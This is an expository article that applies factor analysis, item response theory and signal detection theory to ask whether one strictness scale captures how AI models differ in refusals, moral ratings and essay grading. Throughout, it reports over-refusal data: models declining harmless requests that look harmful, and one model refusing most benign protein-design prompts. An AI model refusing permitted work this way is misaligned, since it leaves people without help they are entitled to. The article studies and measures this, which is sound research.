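# Whether a Single Strictness Scale Can Describe How AI Models Differ in Their Values

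## The question and the terms needed to test it

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often receive requests where a good response depends on what is right, permitted or harmful. For example, a user might ask for help with something dangerous, or ask whether a friend behaved badly. A model's normative behaviour is how it responds in such cases, including whether it helps or refuses, whether it condemns or excuses, and which values it puts ahead of others. This behaviour differs between developers' models and between versions from the same developer, and people usually describe the difference by calling one model stricter than another.

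Observations support the description. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, put the same request to four consumer chatbots in May and June 2026. Anthropic's Claude refused however the researchers worded the request, while Google's Gemini produced harmful material. Meta's chatbot ended the exchange at the outset, and OpenAI's ChatGPT fell in between. In May 2026, the refusal rates of 19 leading models ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent on identical prompts from *RefusalBench*, a set about biological research.

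Someone who calls Claude stricter than Gemini is predicting how the two models will respond to requests that neither has been given yet. That prediction requires a strictness axis, which is a single scale from lenient to strict on which each model holds the same position in every context. A context can be a topic, a professional field, a type of user, a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or a type of conflict between values. If such an axis exists, one number per model is enough to support the prediction. Otherwise, the number is an average over the contexts the testers happened to choose, and choosing others could change the order of the models.

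### Refusing, condemning and marking down

The word "strict" covers three kinds of behaviour. The most familiar is refusing requests, which the audit and *RefusalBench* both measured. Testers distinguish harmful-request refusal, which is declining a request labelled harmful in the test, from over-refusal, which is declining a harmless request, usually one that looks harmful.

A model can also be strict by judging conduct harshly when asked. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models to rate 116 short scenes, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers, from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). On average, the models rated breaches of care, fairness and liberty more severely than a national sample of Americans had, and breaches of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely.

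Developers and schools also use models to grade essays and to score the answers of other models, and some of these judges give low marks to everyone. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, defines severity as a rater's systematic tendency to score low or high relative to a reference. In that study, 12 models graded the same 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below them. All twelve agreed with the human ranking of the essays about equally well (correlations of 0.47 to 0.56), so severity is separate from skill at telling good essays from bad. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports a similar separation between accuracy and leniency. The judges were 96.5 per cent accurate on average, but their leniency on near-agreement items ranged from 0 per cent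 for GPT-5.5 to 100 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Even when models are used as markers, their order of strictness can change with the task. Llama 3.3 70B marked English essays 19.1 per cent of the score range below the human marks, compared with 18.4 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, although the order in English also changed when Sunkavalli reworded the marking instructions. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) found in *CyclicJudge* that Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient of five judges on a test of general conversation and among the harshest on a test of mental-health support.

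A model that is strict in one of these ways may not be strict in the others. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) found that open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) recognised a harm as wrong but provided guidance for it anyway 4 per cent of the time for trafficking and 79 per cent of the time for surveillance. On surveillance, these models would therefore seem severe if assessed only on their judgements, but lax if assessed only on the help they gave.

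The opposite gap also exists. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) collected responses from 18 model configurations to requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority, or where an exception was justified. The models refused 75.4 per cent of these requests. In 57.5 per cent of cases they engaged with the reason the rule did not deserve obedience, but they still tended to refuse. A similar split may exist inside the models, since in two of the four that *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) examined, refusal draws on a narrow representation of harm rather than on moral content in general.

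### Three invented models

Suppose that three models, X, Y and Z, refuse the following percentages of requests in three contexts.

| Model | Medicine | Computer security | Politics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Y | 80 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Z | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

X and Y fit a strictness axis. Y's refusal rate is 20 percentage points higher than X's in every context, so anyone who knows X's rates and that one figure can calculate all of Y's. Both models refuse more often in medicine than in politics. This is consistent with a strictness axis, which describes differences between models and allows refusal rates to vary by any amount between contexts.

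X and Z have the same average but opposite patterns. A leaderboard that showed only averages would list them as equally strict, even though X refuses three times as many medical requests, a difference that would matter to a hospital choosing between them. Y's average is 20 points higher than Z's, but Z refuses more political requests, so which of the two is stricter depends on the context. Adding Z to the table introduces a model-by-context interaction, which is the part of a model's behaviour in a context that its own average and the context's average do not predict.

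On a single strictness scale, if model Y is stricter than model Z on one set of requests, Y cannot be more lenient than Z on another, apart from chance variation in a finite test. The gap between them in percentage points does not have to stay the same. Gaps have to shrink near 0 and 100 per cent, since no model can refuse 20 points more than one that already refuses 90 per cent of requests.

Real panels of models are less consistent than X and Y but more consistent than X and Z. *PowerBench* (2026) compares three types of power-shifting request with a control. Its 24 models had average refusal rates between 1.3 and 35.2 per cent. The order of the models in one request type correlated with their order in another at between 0.61 and 0.88, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. Most models roughly kept their places, but some moved. How much the order can change before a single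 axis no longer describes the models is partly a statistical question, so the remaining terms come from statistics.

### From a table of answers to a latent factor

Every test of the axis starts from a table with one row per model and one column per test item. AIMS's *XSTest* table, from a Stanford laboratory, covers 81 models and 450 prompts, and each cell holds a 1 for a correct response or a 0 for an incorrect one. Some of the prompts are harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the others are unsafe requests that resemble them. Researchers often combine the items of each test first, which leaves one score per model per test.

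Correlation across models measures whether the models that score high in one column also score high in another. With X, Y and Z as the rows, medicine and computer security correlate at 0.76, computer security and politics at 0, and medicine and politics at −0.65. (Three models are far too few to make these figures reliable.) If Z had refused 40, 20 and 0 per cent, 20 points less than X in every column, all three correlations would have been 1.

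A latent factor is an unobserved dimension that researchers infer from correlations of this kind. The method, factor analysis, treats each test score as the factor multiplied by a weight, called the test's loading, plus a remainder specific to that test. Suppose three tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 on a single factor. The correlation between any two tests should then equal the product of their loadings, which gives 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40 for the three pairs. If the observed correlations are close to these values, one factor is enough to account for them. If the tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 instead correlate at 0.7, they share something beyond the factor, and the analyst has reason to add a second factor.

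Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the differences between models on that test that the factor reproduces. Here the shares are 81, 64 and 25 per cent, and their average, 57 per cent, is the variance explained. A high figure is necessary for a strictness axis but does not establish one, because the common factor might instead be the models' general competence or their familiarity with a style of prompt. The unexplained 43 per cent might come from noise or from many models like Z.

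Factor analysis can be exploratory or confirmatory. In an exploratory analysis, the correlations determine the number of factors and which tests load on them. Since the software can always extract one more factor, the researcher needs a stopping rule. One common rule, Horn's parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than the factor of the same rank does in random data of the same size. Other rules measure how much the correlations implied by the factors differ from the observed ones. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher specifies beforehand which tests load on which factor, then checks how well that model fits the data. This tests a theory in a way that exploration does not. For example, someone who believes in a strictness axis can specify a single factor on which every refusal test loads, and may find that the model fits poorly.

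Either way, the answer is specific to the tests and the model pool, the set of models used to compute it. Studies of model capabilities have already had this problem. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of how psychological measurement is applied to AI, describes two studies that found a single general factor and one that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) across 27 tasks. The review attributes the disagreement to differences in the models and benchmarks.

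Model pools are also small. Tests for humans commonly draw on thousands of people. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models, to their knowledge more than any earlier study of this kind, and 134 of those models had complete enough data for factor analysis. They also point out that researchers' names for factors summarise patterns of loadings, and that nobody has yet validated them as real attributes of models.

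### The item response model

Adding up passes treats every item as equally informative. Some items are useless for comparing models, because every model passes them or every model fails. Item response theory, a family of methods from educational testing, estimates the properties of the items and of the test-takers together. Its two-parameter version gives the probability that a model passes an item as

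P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The latent score θ is the model's estimated position on the factor. Many papers call it ability, but that word fits poorly when the behaviour is refusing. The difficulty b is the latent score at which a model passes the item half the time. The item discrimination a measures how sharply the item separates models with high latent scores from models with low ones.

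If an item has a = 2 and b = 0, a model with θ = 1 passes it with probability σ(2) = 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 0.88, and a model with θ = −1 passes it with probability 0.12. One answer from each model is fair evidence of which has the higher θ. If a is 0.5 instead, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, and it takes many such items to tell the models apart.

A simpler version, the Rasch model, gives all items the same discrimination. AIMS fitted it to four fifths of the XSTest cells and predicted the rest with an accuracy of 0.899, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This may be weaker support for one dimension than it seems, because a good part of the accuracy may come from the prompts. A method given only the list of prompts that trip up most models would also beat guessing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold among the items of each benchmark,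 so they preferred the two-parameter version.

The extra parameter is hard to estimate reliably when there are few models. In one test, the 25 items from the AdvBench benchmark that discriminated best in one half of the pool of models kept only 28 per cent of their discrimination in the other half. Restraining extreme estimates raised this to 68 per cent.

With one θ per model and a positive a on every item, a model with a higher θ is more likely to pass each item. If a pass means a refusal, this equation describes the strictness axis, and it cannot fit X, Y and Z. To fit the medicine items, Y must have the highest θ and Z the lowest, but to fit the politics items, Z must have the highest. Giving the politics items a negative a does not solve the problem, because X would then have to refuse more than Y on politics, and it refuses less.

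### What the tests count as a pass

The equation works for any definition of a pass, and the tests differ in theirs.

| Kind of test | What earns a high score | Score of a model that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (HarmBench, SORRY-Bench) | Refusing | The maximum |
| Harmless requests that look harmful (OR-Bench-Hard) | Answering | Zero |
| Questions that invite common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | A truthful answer | Depends on how the scorer treats refusals |
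| Short moral scenes | No pass; a higher rating is harsher | No rating to record |
| Essay marking | No pass; lower marks than a human's are more severe | No marks to record |

The sign of a correlation depends on these choices. In the data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, latent scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 with each other and at −0.77 and −0.67, respectively, with scores on OR-Bench-Hard. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. The tests therefore agree as measures of strictness but conflict as measures of safety, since models that do well on one kind of test tend to do badly on the other.

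The three correlations average −0.18, which suggests that the tests have little in common. Reversing the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard, so that over-refusal earns a high score, raises the average to 0.78 with the same answers from the same models. The reversal also makes the combined score easier to estimate. The researchers' software chose 25 items for each model as it went along, and the ranking based on those items correlated with the full ranking at 0.79 before the reversal and 0.96 after it.

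Some published scores deliberately mix the two directions. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. The company included harmless requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise rank first. The index rates good behaviour, and a lenient model and an overcautious one can get the same middling score, so it cannot show where a model falls between lenient and strict. It also leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the correct response is a matter of judgement and models have the most room to differ in their values.

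### Five positions

Researchers' results point towards five different answers to the question of whether one scale is enough.

1. On the one-axis view, models largely agree about which requests are worse than others and differ in how far along that order they begin to decline, which is how *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian-language test of conduct against professional codes of ethics, describes the models it compared.
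2. On the two-number view, a model needs a threshold (how readily it refuses regardless of whether the request is harmful) and a separation score (how well its refusals distinguish harmful from harmless requests), because a refusal rate alone mixes the two.
3. On the view that there are a few dimensions, a small number of latent factors, of which refusal is only one, reproduce most of the differences between models.
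4. On the context-specific view, patterns like Z's are common and large enough that a model needs a profile, a separate score for each context, and an average over contexts misleads.
5. On the view that measured profiles mostly reflect the test, the wording of the questions, the format of the answers and the choice of scorer produce much of what looks like a difference in values, so that the scores may lack construct validity, which is to say that they may not measure the attribute they are supposed to measure.

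## The case for a single strictness axis

If models differ only in strictness, those that refuse harmful requests more often should also refuse harmless requests that look harmful more often. A developer who made a model more cautious would then also make it refuse more harmless requests. Two benchmarks have produced strong correlations between the two refusal rates. A single strictness scale is also the simplest description, since it needs only one number per model, and there is reason to keep it until a longer description predicts new behaviour better.

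Refusal training may explain the correlation. Developers train models to refuse by showing them examples of harmful requests, and a model may learn to react to features that also appear in harmless requests, such as a mention of bombs or drugs. More training of this sort would raise refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests. Consistent with this, some studies trace refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity.

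### Toxic and harmless prompts in OR-Bench

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from requests close to the boundary between harmless and harmful. Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, such as violence, privacy and self-harm. It then rewrote each one as five requests that should sound harmful but be safe to answer. For instance, it turned a question about breaking into a house into one from someone who had lost their own keys.

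Three other models (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) labeled the rewritten requests as safe or unsafe. Those that the majority labeled safe formed an over-refusal set of 80,000 prompts, and the rest supplied a toxic set of about 600. Because newer models answer most of the 80,000, there is also a hard set, which contains about 1,000 of the prompts that at least three of six large models had refused.

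Among 32 models from 2023 and 2024, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more hard harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Claude 2.1 refused every toxic prompt and 99.8 per cent of the hard harmless ones, while Llama 3.1 70B refused 70 per cent of the toxic prompts and 3 per cent of the hard harmless ones.

Changes to a single model also tended to move refusals of harmless and toxic prompts in the same direction. Between the first and third releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo tested, refusals fell from 57.4 to 12.7 per cent for hard harmless prompts and from 94.7 to 62.1 per cent for toxic ones. A system prompt asking for helpful and safe answers raised both rates in all four models that received it, but the ratio between the two increases varied. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused around 35 per cent more toxic prompts and 55 per cent more harmless ones, while Mistral Large refused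 around 20 per cent more toxic prompts and 10 per cent more harmless ones.

The way the hard set was built might have inflated the correlation, because all six models that helped select its prompts were also among the 32 tested. The full set of 80,000 prompts avoids this problem. Cui and colleagues published refusal rates on it for 20 of the models, and those rates have a rank correlation of 0.88 with refusal of toxic prompts, so selection does not explain the correlation.

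Mislabelled prompts are harder to rule out. In a check against human labels, the three voting models passed 16 per cent of toxic prompts as safe. Cui and colleagues estimate from this that up to 1.8 per cent of the over-refusal set, or about 1,400 prompts, could be toxic. The test would count correct refusals of these prompts as over-refusals. The latest GPT-3.5 Turbo refused only 0.9 per cent of the full set, so mislabelled prompts could account for much of the over-refusal measured in lenient models.

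The correlation also depends heavily on how far apart the extreme models are. Among the 11 models that refused fewer than 15 per cent of the hard harmless prompts, it is only 0.21. Any correlation falls when the range narrows, but people often choose between models that are close together, where the single number was little help. If a single strictness scale were enough, two models that refused the same share of hard harmless prompts would also refuse the same share of toxic ones. GPT-4 Turbo and the latest GPT-3.5 Turbo both refused 12.7 per cent of the hard harmless prompts, but they refused 96.5 and 62.1 per cent of the toxic ones.

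### New prompts and newer models in SSP-Bench

Developers can train on a public benchmark, and scores on the older ones have bunched near the top. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) therefore generates new prompts for each run. A language model writes harmful requests based on a database of documented AI incidents and existing collections of attack prompts. It also uses material from Wikipedia to write harmless questions near the safety boundary. After automated checks, three small models answer each prompt, and their results steer the next round towards prompts that divide models. The final selection gives most weight to prompts on which models disagree.

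The researchers compared 24 models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on a version with 1,768 harmful and 684 harmless prompts. Two people independently labelled 200 of each kind and agreed on 93.5 per cent of the harmful prompts and 99 per cent of the harmless ones.

The order of the models was stable when the system wrote new prompts. Over three runs, Kendall's correlation between rankings averaged 0.93 for harmful prompts and 0.85 for harmless ones. This measure is the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

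Models with higher safety scores also tended to refuse more harmless prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.836. The safety score gives credit for any safe response, not only refusals. The Qwen 3.5 models responded safely to 98 to 99 per cent of harmful prompts but answered only 78 to 84 per cent of harmless ones. Deniz and colleagues call this pattern a "single refusal axis" and suggest that harmful and harmless prompts share too many surface features for current training to separate them.

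The published scores give 0.836 for 20 of the models, and adding the four Gemma 3 models lowers it to 0.77. In the main results, those four responded safely to 84 to 94 per cent of harmful prompts and answered at least 96 per cent of harmless ones, which is better than a single axis would allow. They may not be real exceptions, because a separate table in the paper comparing two judges of the responses gives Gemma 3 27B a safety score of 13.5 per cent instead of 85.5. The lower score would fit the axis well.

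Deniz and colleagues also explain why a strictness axis might exist but not appear on a leaderboard. An established safety ranking, which averages nine tests, had a Kendall correlation of −0.016 with the ranking on their new harmful prompts. Seven of the nine tests measure whether models refuse harmful requests, and the average of those seven correlated with the new ranking at 0.67. The other two check models' output for harmful language. Models that refuse readily scored low on these two, so averaging all nine cancelled the agreement.

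This defence works only if researchers can say in advance which tests measure strictness, but tests of over-refusal do not all agree. SSP-Bench's over-refusal scores have rank correlations of 0.78 with OR-Bench, 0.65 with a test based on WildGuard and 0.43 with OK-Test, but −0.25 with XSTest. (The paper's text gives 0.327 for XSTest, but its table shows that this is the p-value.) With so few models, −0.25 is indistinguishable from zero, so the result shows a lack of agreement, not that the two tests rank models in opposite orders.

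Deniz and colleagues infer that XSTest measures a different aspect of over-refusal. If so, "over-refusal" is a label for at least two behaviours, and a high score on one test is weak evidence of a high score on the other. Alternatively, XSTest may have become too easy. Cui and colleagues reported that Llama 3 70B already answered nearly all of its 250 harmless prompts, and a test that almost every model passes cannot rank them reliably. Harder prompts of the same type would help decide between these explanations, because the tests should agree again if XSTest's easiness is the only problem. This matters for the strictness axis because other studies find no correlation between the two kinds of refusal, and the choice of test may be part of the reason.

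### One severity value for each judge

The clearest mathematical version of the one-axis view comes from research on human examiners, some of whom mark more harshly than others. The many-facet Rasch model extends the Rasch model to scores with several levels and adds a term for each judge. When a judge chooses between two neighbouring scores, k − 1 and k, the model gives the odds as

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = q − d − s − t.

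Here q is the quality of the text, d is the difficulty of the criterion, s is the severity of the judge and t is the difficulty of the step from k − 1 to k. (Papers usually write θ for q, but θ already stands for a model's latent score.)

Suppose d and t are zero and an essay has q = 1. A judge with s = 0 gives it the higher of the two scores with probability 0.73, and a judge with s = 2 does so with probability 0.27. For a better essay, with q = 3, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.73. The gap between the judges is smaller in percentage points but is still 2 in log odds.

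The equation has no term that pairs a particular judge with a particular text or criterion, so the difference between two judges must be the same for every text and criterion, and the difference between two texts must be the same for every judge. This requirement is called invariance. When the equation fits the data poorly, researchers in the Rasch tradition treat this as evidence of a problem with the questions, the judges or the attribute they set out to measure, rather than adding terms to improve the fit.

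The same equation expresses the one-axis view of refusal if q is the harmfulness of a request and the two scores are "answer" and "refuse". The equation subtracts severity, s, so a high value always means lower scores. Lower scores mean a stricter judge in marking, but here they would mean fewer refusals and so a more lenient model.

Published studies differ in the same way. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) applied the equation to 17 open-weight models that graded 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied it to nine models that answered ten questions about social media comments, from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide.

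| Study | What a high score means | What a higher severity value means |
|---|---|---|
| Sunkavalli | A good essay | Harsher marking |
| Cong and colleagues | A good summary | Harsher marking |
| Sachdeva and Boudol | A hateful comment | Fewer comments flagged as hateful |

All nine models in the study of hateful comments had lower severity values than the median human, but they were stricter in the everyday sense because they flagged comments more readily. Sunkavalli reports severity on two scales with opposite signs, so Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harshest judge of the Brazilian essays, has a severity of +2.34 in log odds and −189 in points.

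### Whether severity stays the same

Invariance has some support. Deniz and colleagues had two judge models assess the same responses to harmful prompts. One judge was much more lenient, rating 96 per cent of the responses safe on average compared with the other's 75 per cent, but both ranked the models that had written the responses in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.968).

The models' severity was less constant across questions about hateful comments. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each pairing of a model with a question, and 30 of the 90 terms differed significantly from zero. All nine models were more likely to call a comment hate speech than their overall severity implied. Most were less likely to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide.

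These departures weaken the case for a strictness axis less than their number suggests. The researchers had fixed the difficulty of each question at its value for human raters, so a shift shared by all nine models shows that models read the question differently from people, but it doesn't change the order of the models. But the models did shift in different directions when the researchers compared comments by target group. All nine flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, while for comments about Black people, the less capable models flagged more readily and the more capable ones generally less readily. The shifts were statistically significant for 82 of the 126 pairings of model and target group, although with almost 6,000 comments, even small effects can be significant.

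Cong and colleagues measured the disagreement left after the equation accounted for severity and its other terms, and counted a judgement as hard if this remainder was above the median for the whole panel of models. Of the judgements about consistency (whether the source article supports the summary), 74.7 per cent were hard, compared with 34.8 per cent of those about coherence. One severity value per judge therefore describes judgements on some criteria much better than on others. Because the measure averages error size over all 17 judges, it cannot show whether a particular judge becomes stricter on consistency.

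The essay study allows a more direct comparison, because every judge marked every Brazilian essay three times. Sunkavalli attributes 16.7 per cent of the variation in marks to differences in the judges' average severity. Another 14.3 per cent comes from judges being unusually harsh or lenient on particular essays, excluding the noise between repeated markings. Average severity therefore accounts for only slightly more than half of the systematic differences between judges.

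Rewording the marking instructions changed the order of severity much more in English than in Portuguese. Sunkavalli reports a Kendall correlation between the old and new orders of 0.56 in English and 0.89 in Portuguese.

Severity also changed in all five comparisons between an older and a newer model. Claude Sonnet became 45 points more lenient from version 4 to 4.5, then 133 points harsher from 4.5 to 4.6. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more lenient than Nova Lite. These shifts are compatible with a single axis, because each version can have its own position on it. But one version's severity is little help in predicting the next version's, so a claim such as "Claude is strict" needs to specify the version.

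### The argument from simplicity

Suppose researchers test 20 models in 10 contexts. A strictness axis needs 30 numbers, one for each model and one for each context, while a full set of profiles needs 200, one for each model in each context. Because the profiles have more numbers to adjust, they will always fit the existing results at least as well, but some of the variation they capture will be due to chance. If a model refuses half of all requests in every context and each context has only 20 prompts, its measured refusal rates will typically differ from 50 per cent by about 11 percentage points. These differences would look like a profile even though the model behaves identically everywhere. A fair comparison would estimate both descriptions from some of the prompts and test which better predicts the responses to the rest.

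Sunkavalli compared ways of correcting a judge's marks. For each method, Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human marks to fit a correction, then tested it on 400 other essays.

| Correction | Typical error on new essays (points out of 1000) |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| One number: add or subtract a fixed amount | 160 |
| Two numbers: also stretch or compress the marks | 154 |
| A flexible curve that matches the whole distribution of marks | 178 |

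Correcting for a single severity value per judge reduced the error by 31 points. Adding a second number reduced it slightly more, but not by enough to distinguish the two methods reliably. The flexible curve could fit the 100 essays most closely, but it predicted new essays worse than the single number did. Even the best correction left an error of 154 points, so none of these methods described the judges well.

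The result also depends on how much the new cases differ from the old. Among the Brazilian essays, a judge's severity on one topic typically differed from its overall severity by only about 16 points, while judges typically differed from each other by 64, so one severity value per judge was enough for a new topic. Between the Brazilian and English essays, however, severity relative to human markers changed markedly for 5 of the 11 judges that scored both. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones, on the same essays, also changed severity by similar amounts for several judges. Severity therefore had to be measured again for a new type of test.

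## The case for two numbers, a refusal threshold and a separation score

In OR-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo and the latest GPT-3.5 Turbo refused the same share of hard harmless prompts, but GPT-4 Turbo refused many more of the toxic prompts. One strictness score cannot describe this difference in how well the models separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. On the two-number view, each model therefore needs a separation score (d′) as well as a threshold (c).

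Separating the two numbers helps a developer decide what to fix. Lowering a model's refusal threshold makes it refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. Making the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can reduce both mistaken refusals and mistaken compliance.

### Calculating the two numbers

Both numbers come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people decide whether a faint signal is present. Applied to refusals, the theory assumes that each request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm. Harmful requests give more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap because some harmless requests look more dangerous than some harmful ones. The model refuses whenever the evidence exceeds its threshold.

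A test supplies two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. From these,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.9) = 1.28 and z(0.1) = −1.28. Separation, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two groups of requests, in units of their spread. At d′ = 0, a model refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between the groups, and a negative c means the model refuses readily.

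Three invented models show how the numbers work. The table assumes a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

| Model | H | F | Requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 60% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 40% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.50 | 60% | 0.52 | −0.26 |

A and B have the same separation, so raising A's threshold by 0.76 would give it B's two refusal rates. A and C refuse the same share of requests, so they would rank as equally strict by refusal rate, but C refuses far more harmless requests than A does. Moving C's threshold would not solve this, because to refuse 90 per cent of harmful requests, as A does, C would have to refuse 78 per cent of harmless ones.

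Some researchers use a simpler measure of separation, Youden's J, which is H − F. It is 0.6 for A and B and 0.2 for C. J doesn't assume bell curves, but it depends partly on the threshold. A model with A's d′ of 1.81 has a J of 0.63 if its threshold, c, is at the midpoint and only 0.27 if c is 1.5, because a model that refuses almost nothing cannot have a large gap between its two rates. A low J can therefore mean poor separation or an extreme threshold.

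Rates of 0 and 100 per cent need correcting because z is infinite at both. The usual correction adds a half to the number of refusals and one to the number of requests. A model that refuses eight out of eight harmful requests then has an H of 8.5/9, or 0.94.

### What system prompts change

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) used both numbers to find out what changes when a system prompt alters a model's refusals. They wrote 72 system prompts for eight purposes, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. Each purpose had three levels of clarity, from a vague instruction to explicit conditions with a default for doubtful cases, and each level had three wordings.

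Ten open-weight models answered 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests from HarmBench and XSTest under every prompt. To save money, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 28 to 30 requests, all from XSTest.

The researchers measured each factor's effect with partial η², which ranges from 0 to 1. It is the variation due to that factor divided by the sum of that variation and the variation that no factor explains.

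| Factor | Effect on separation | Effect on threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Which model answered | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Purpose of the system prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity of the system prompt | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

Models differed greatly in both numbers. Separation ranged from 0.98 for a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek R1's output to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. System prompts had a smaller effect, mainly on the threshold. The average threshold (c) fell from 0.553 under prompts that favoured answering to 0.302 under prompts that favoured refusing, and it fell for all 13 models. For a model with the study's average separation (d′) of about 2.37, this change would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74 to 81 per cent and refusals of harmless ones from 4 to 7 per cent.

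Clearer prompts also lowered the threshold, from 0.506 at the vaguest level to 0.363 at the most detailed, while separation stayed close to 2.4. Telling models more exactly when to refuse made them refuse more often, but did not make them reliably better at choosing which requests to refuse. These results show that a developer can change the threshold while leaving separation nearly the same, so neither number is redundant.

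The scores of the three frontier models are fragile because the 28 requests put to all 13 models included only eight harmful ones. In a single run, a model that answers one of the eight scores 0.63 lower on d′ than one that refuses them all. The gap between GPT-6 Astra (3.14) and Claude Opus 5.5 (2.88) is less than half that. Repeating the requests under many system prompts evens out chance variation in the answers, but it does not make the eight harmful requests more representative. The conclusion about system prompts does not depend on these three models, because among the ten open-weight models, a prompt's purpose had an effect of 0.360 on the threshold and 0.063 on separation.

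### Refusal rates and separation on biology prompts

The prompts in *RefusalBench* come in 47 sets of three. Each set describes one protein-design task with targets at three levels of biological risk: a human protein (harmless), a protein from a dangerous pathogen (borderline), and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms (dual-use). *RefusalBench* calculates J by subtracting a model's refusal rate on the harmless prompts from its rate on the dual-use ones. A second version of J replaces the dual-use prompts with 15 openly harmful requests that any well-aligned model should refuse.

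| Model | All prompts refused | Harmless refused | Dual-use refused | J (dual-use) | J (openly harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
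| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 0.379 | 0.064 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 2.7% | 0.4% | 6.8% | 0.064 | 0.889 |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate but almost no separation, because it refused nearly everything. Grok 4.20 had the highest separation score (J) on the dual-use prompts but was only seventh by refusal rate. Ranking the models' safety by refusal rate would put these two in the wrong order.

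However, J exaggerates some differences in separation. Converting the published rates to d′ gives about 2.8 for Grok 4.20 and 3.3 for Claude Opus 4.5, although Grok has the higher J. If Grok's threshold fell until it refused as many harmless prompts as Opus 4.5, the equations predict that it would refuse about 99 per cent of the dual-use prompts, close to Opus 4.5's 100 per cent. The two models may separate the prompts about equally well and differ mainly in their thresholds.

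The same problem affects the comparison between Claude versions. J fell from 0.667 for Opus 4.6 to 0.234 for Opus 4.7, which *RefusalBench* describes as a regression in calibration. Both versions refused every dual-use prompt, so a lower threshold could show up only as more refusals of harmless prompts. Opus 4.7 could therefore have a lower threshold but separate the prompts as well as Opus 4.6 did. To distinguish a lower threshold from worse separation, testers would need dual-use prompts that Opus 4.6 sometimes answered.

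It is also unclear whether these numbers describe the models themselves. Safety policy was the stated reason for 99.8 per cent of the Claude models' refusals. This suggests a small set of standard refusals, and a filter outside the model may have produced some of them. A customer sees the same refusals either way, but a filter's threshold could change while the model stayed the same.

### Moving the threshold by other means

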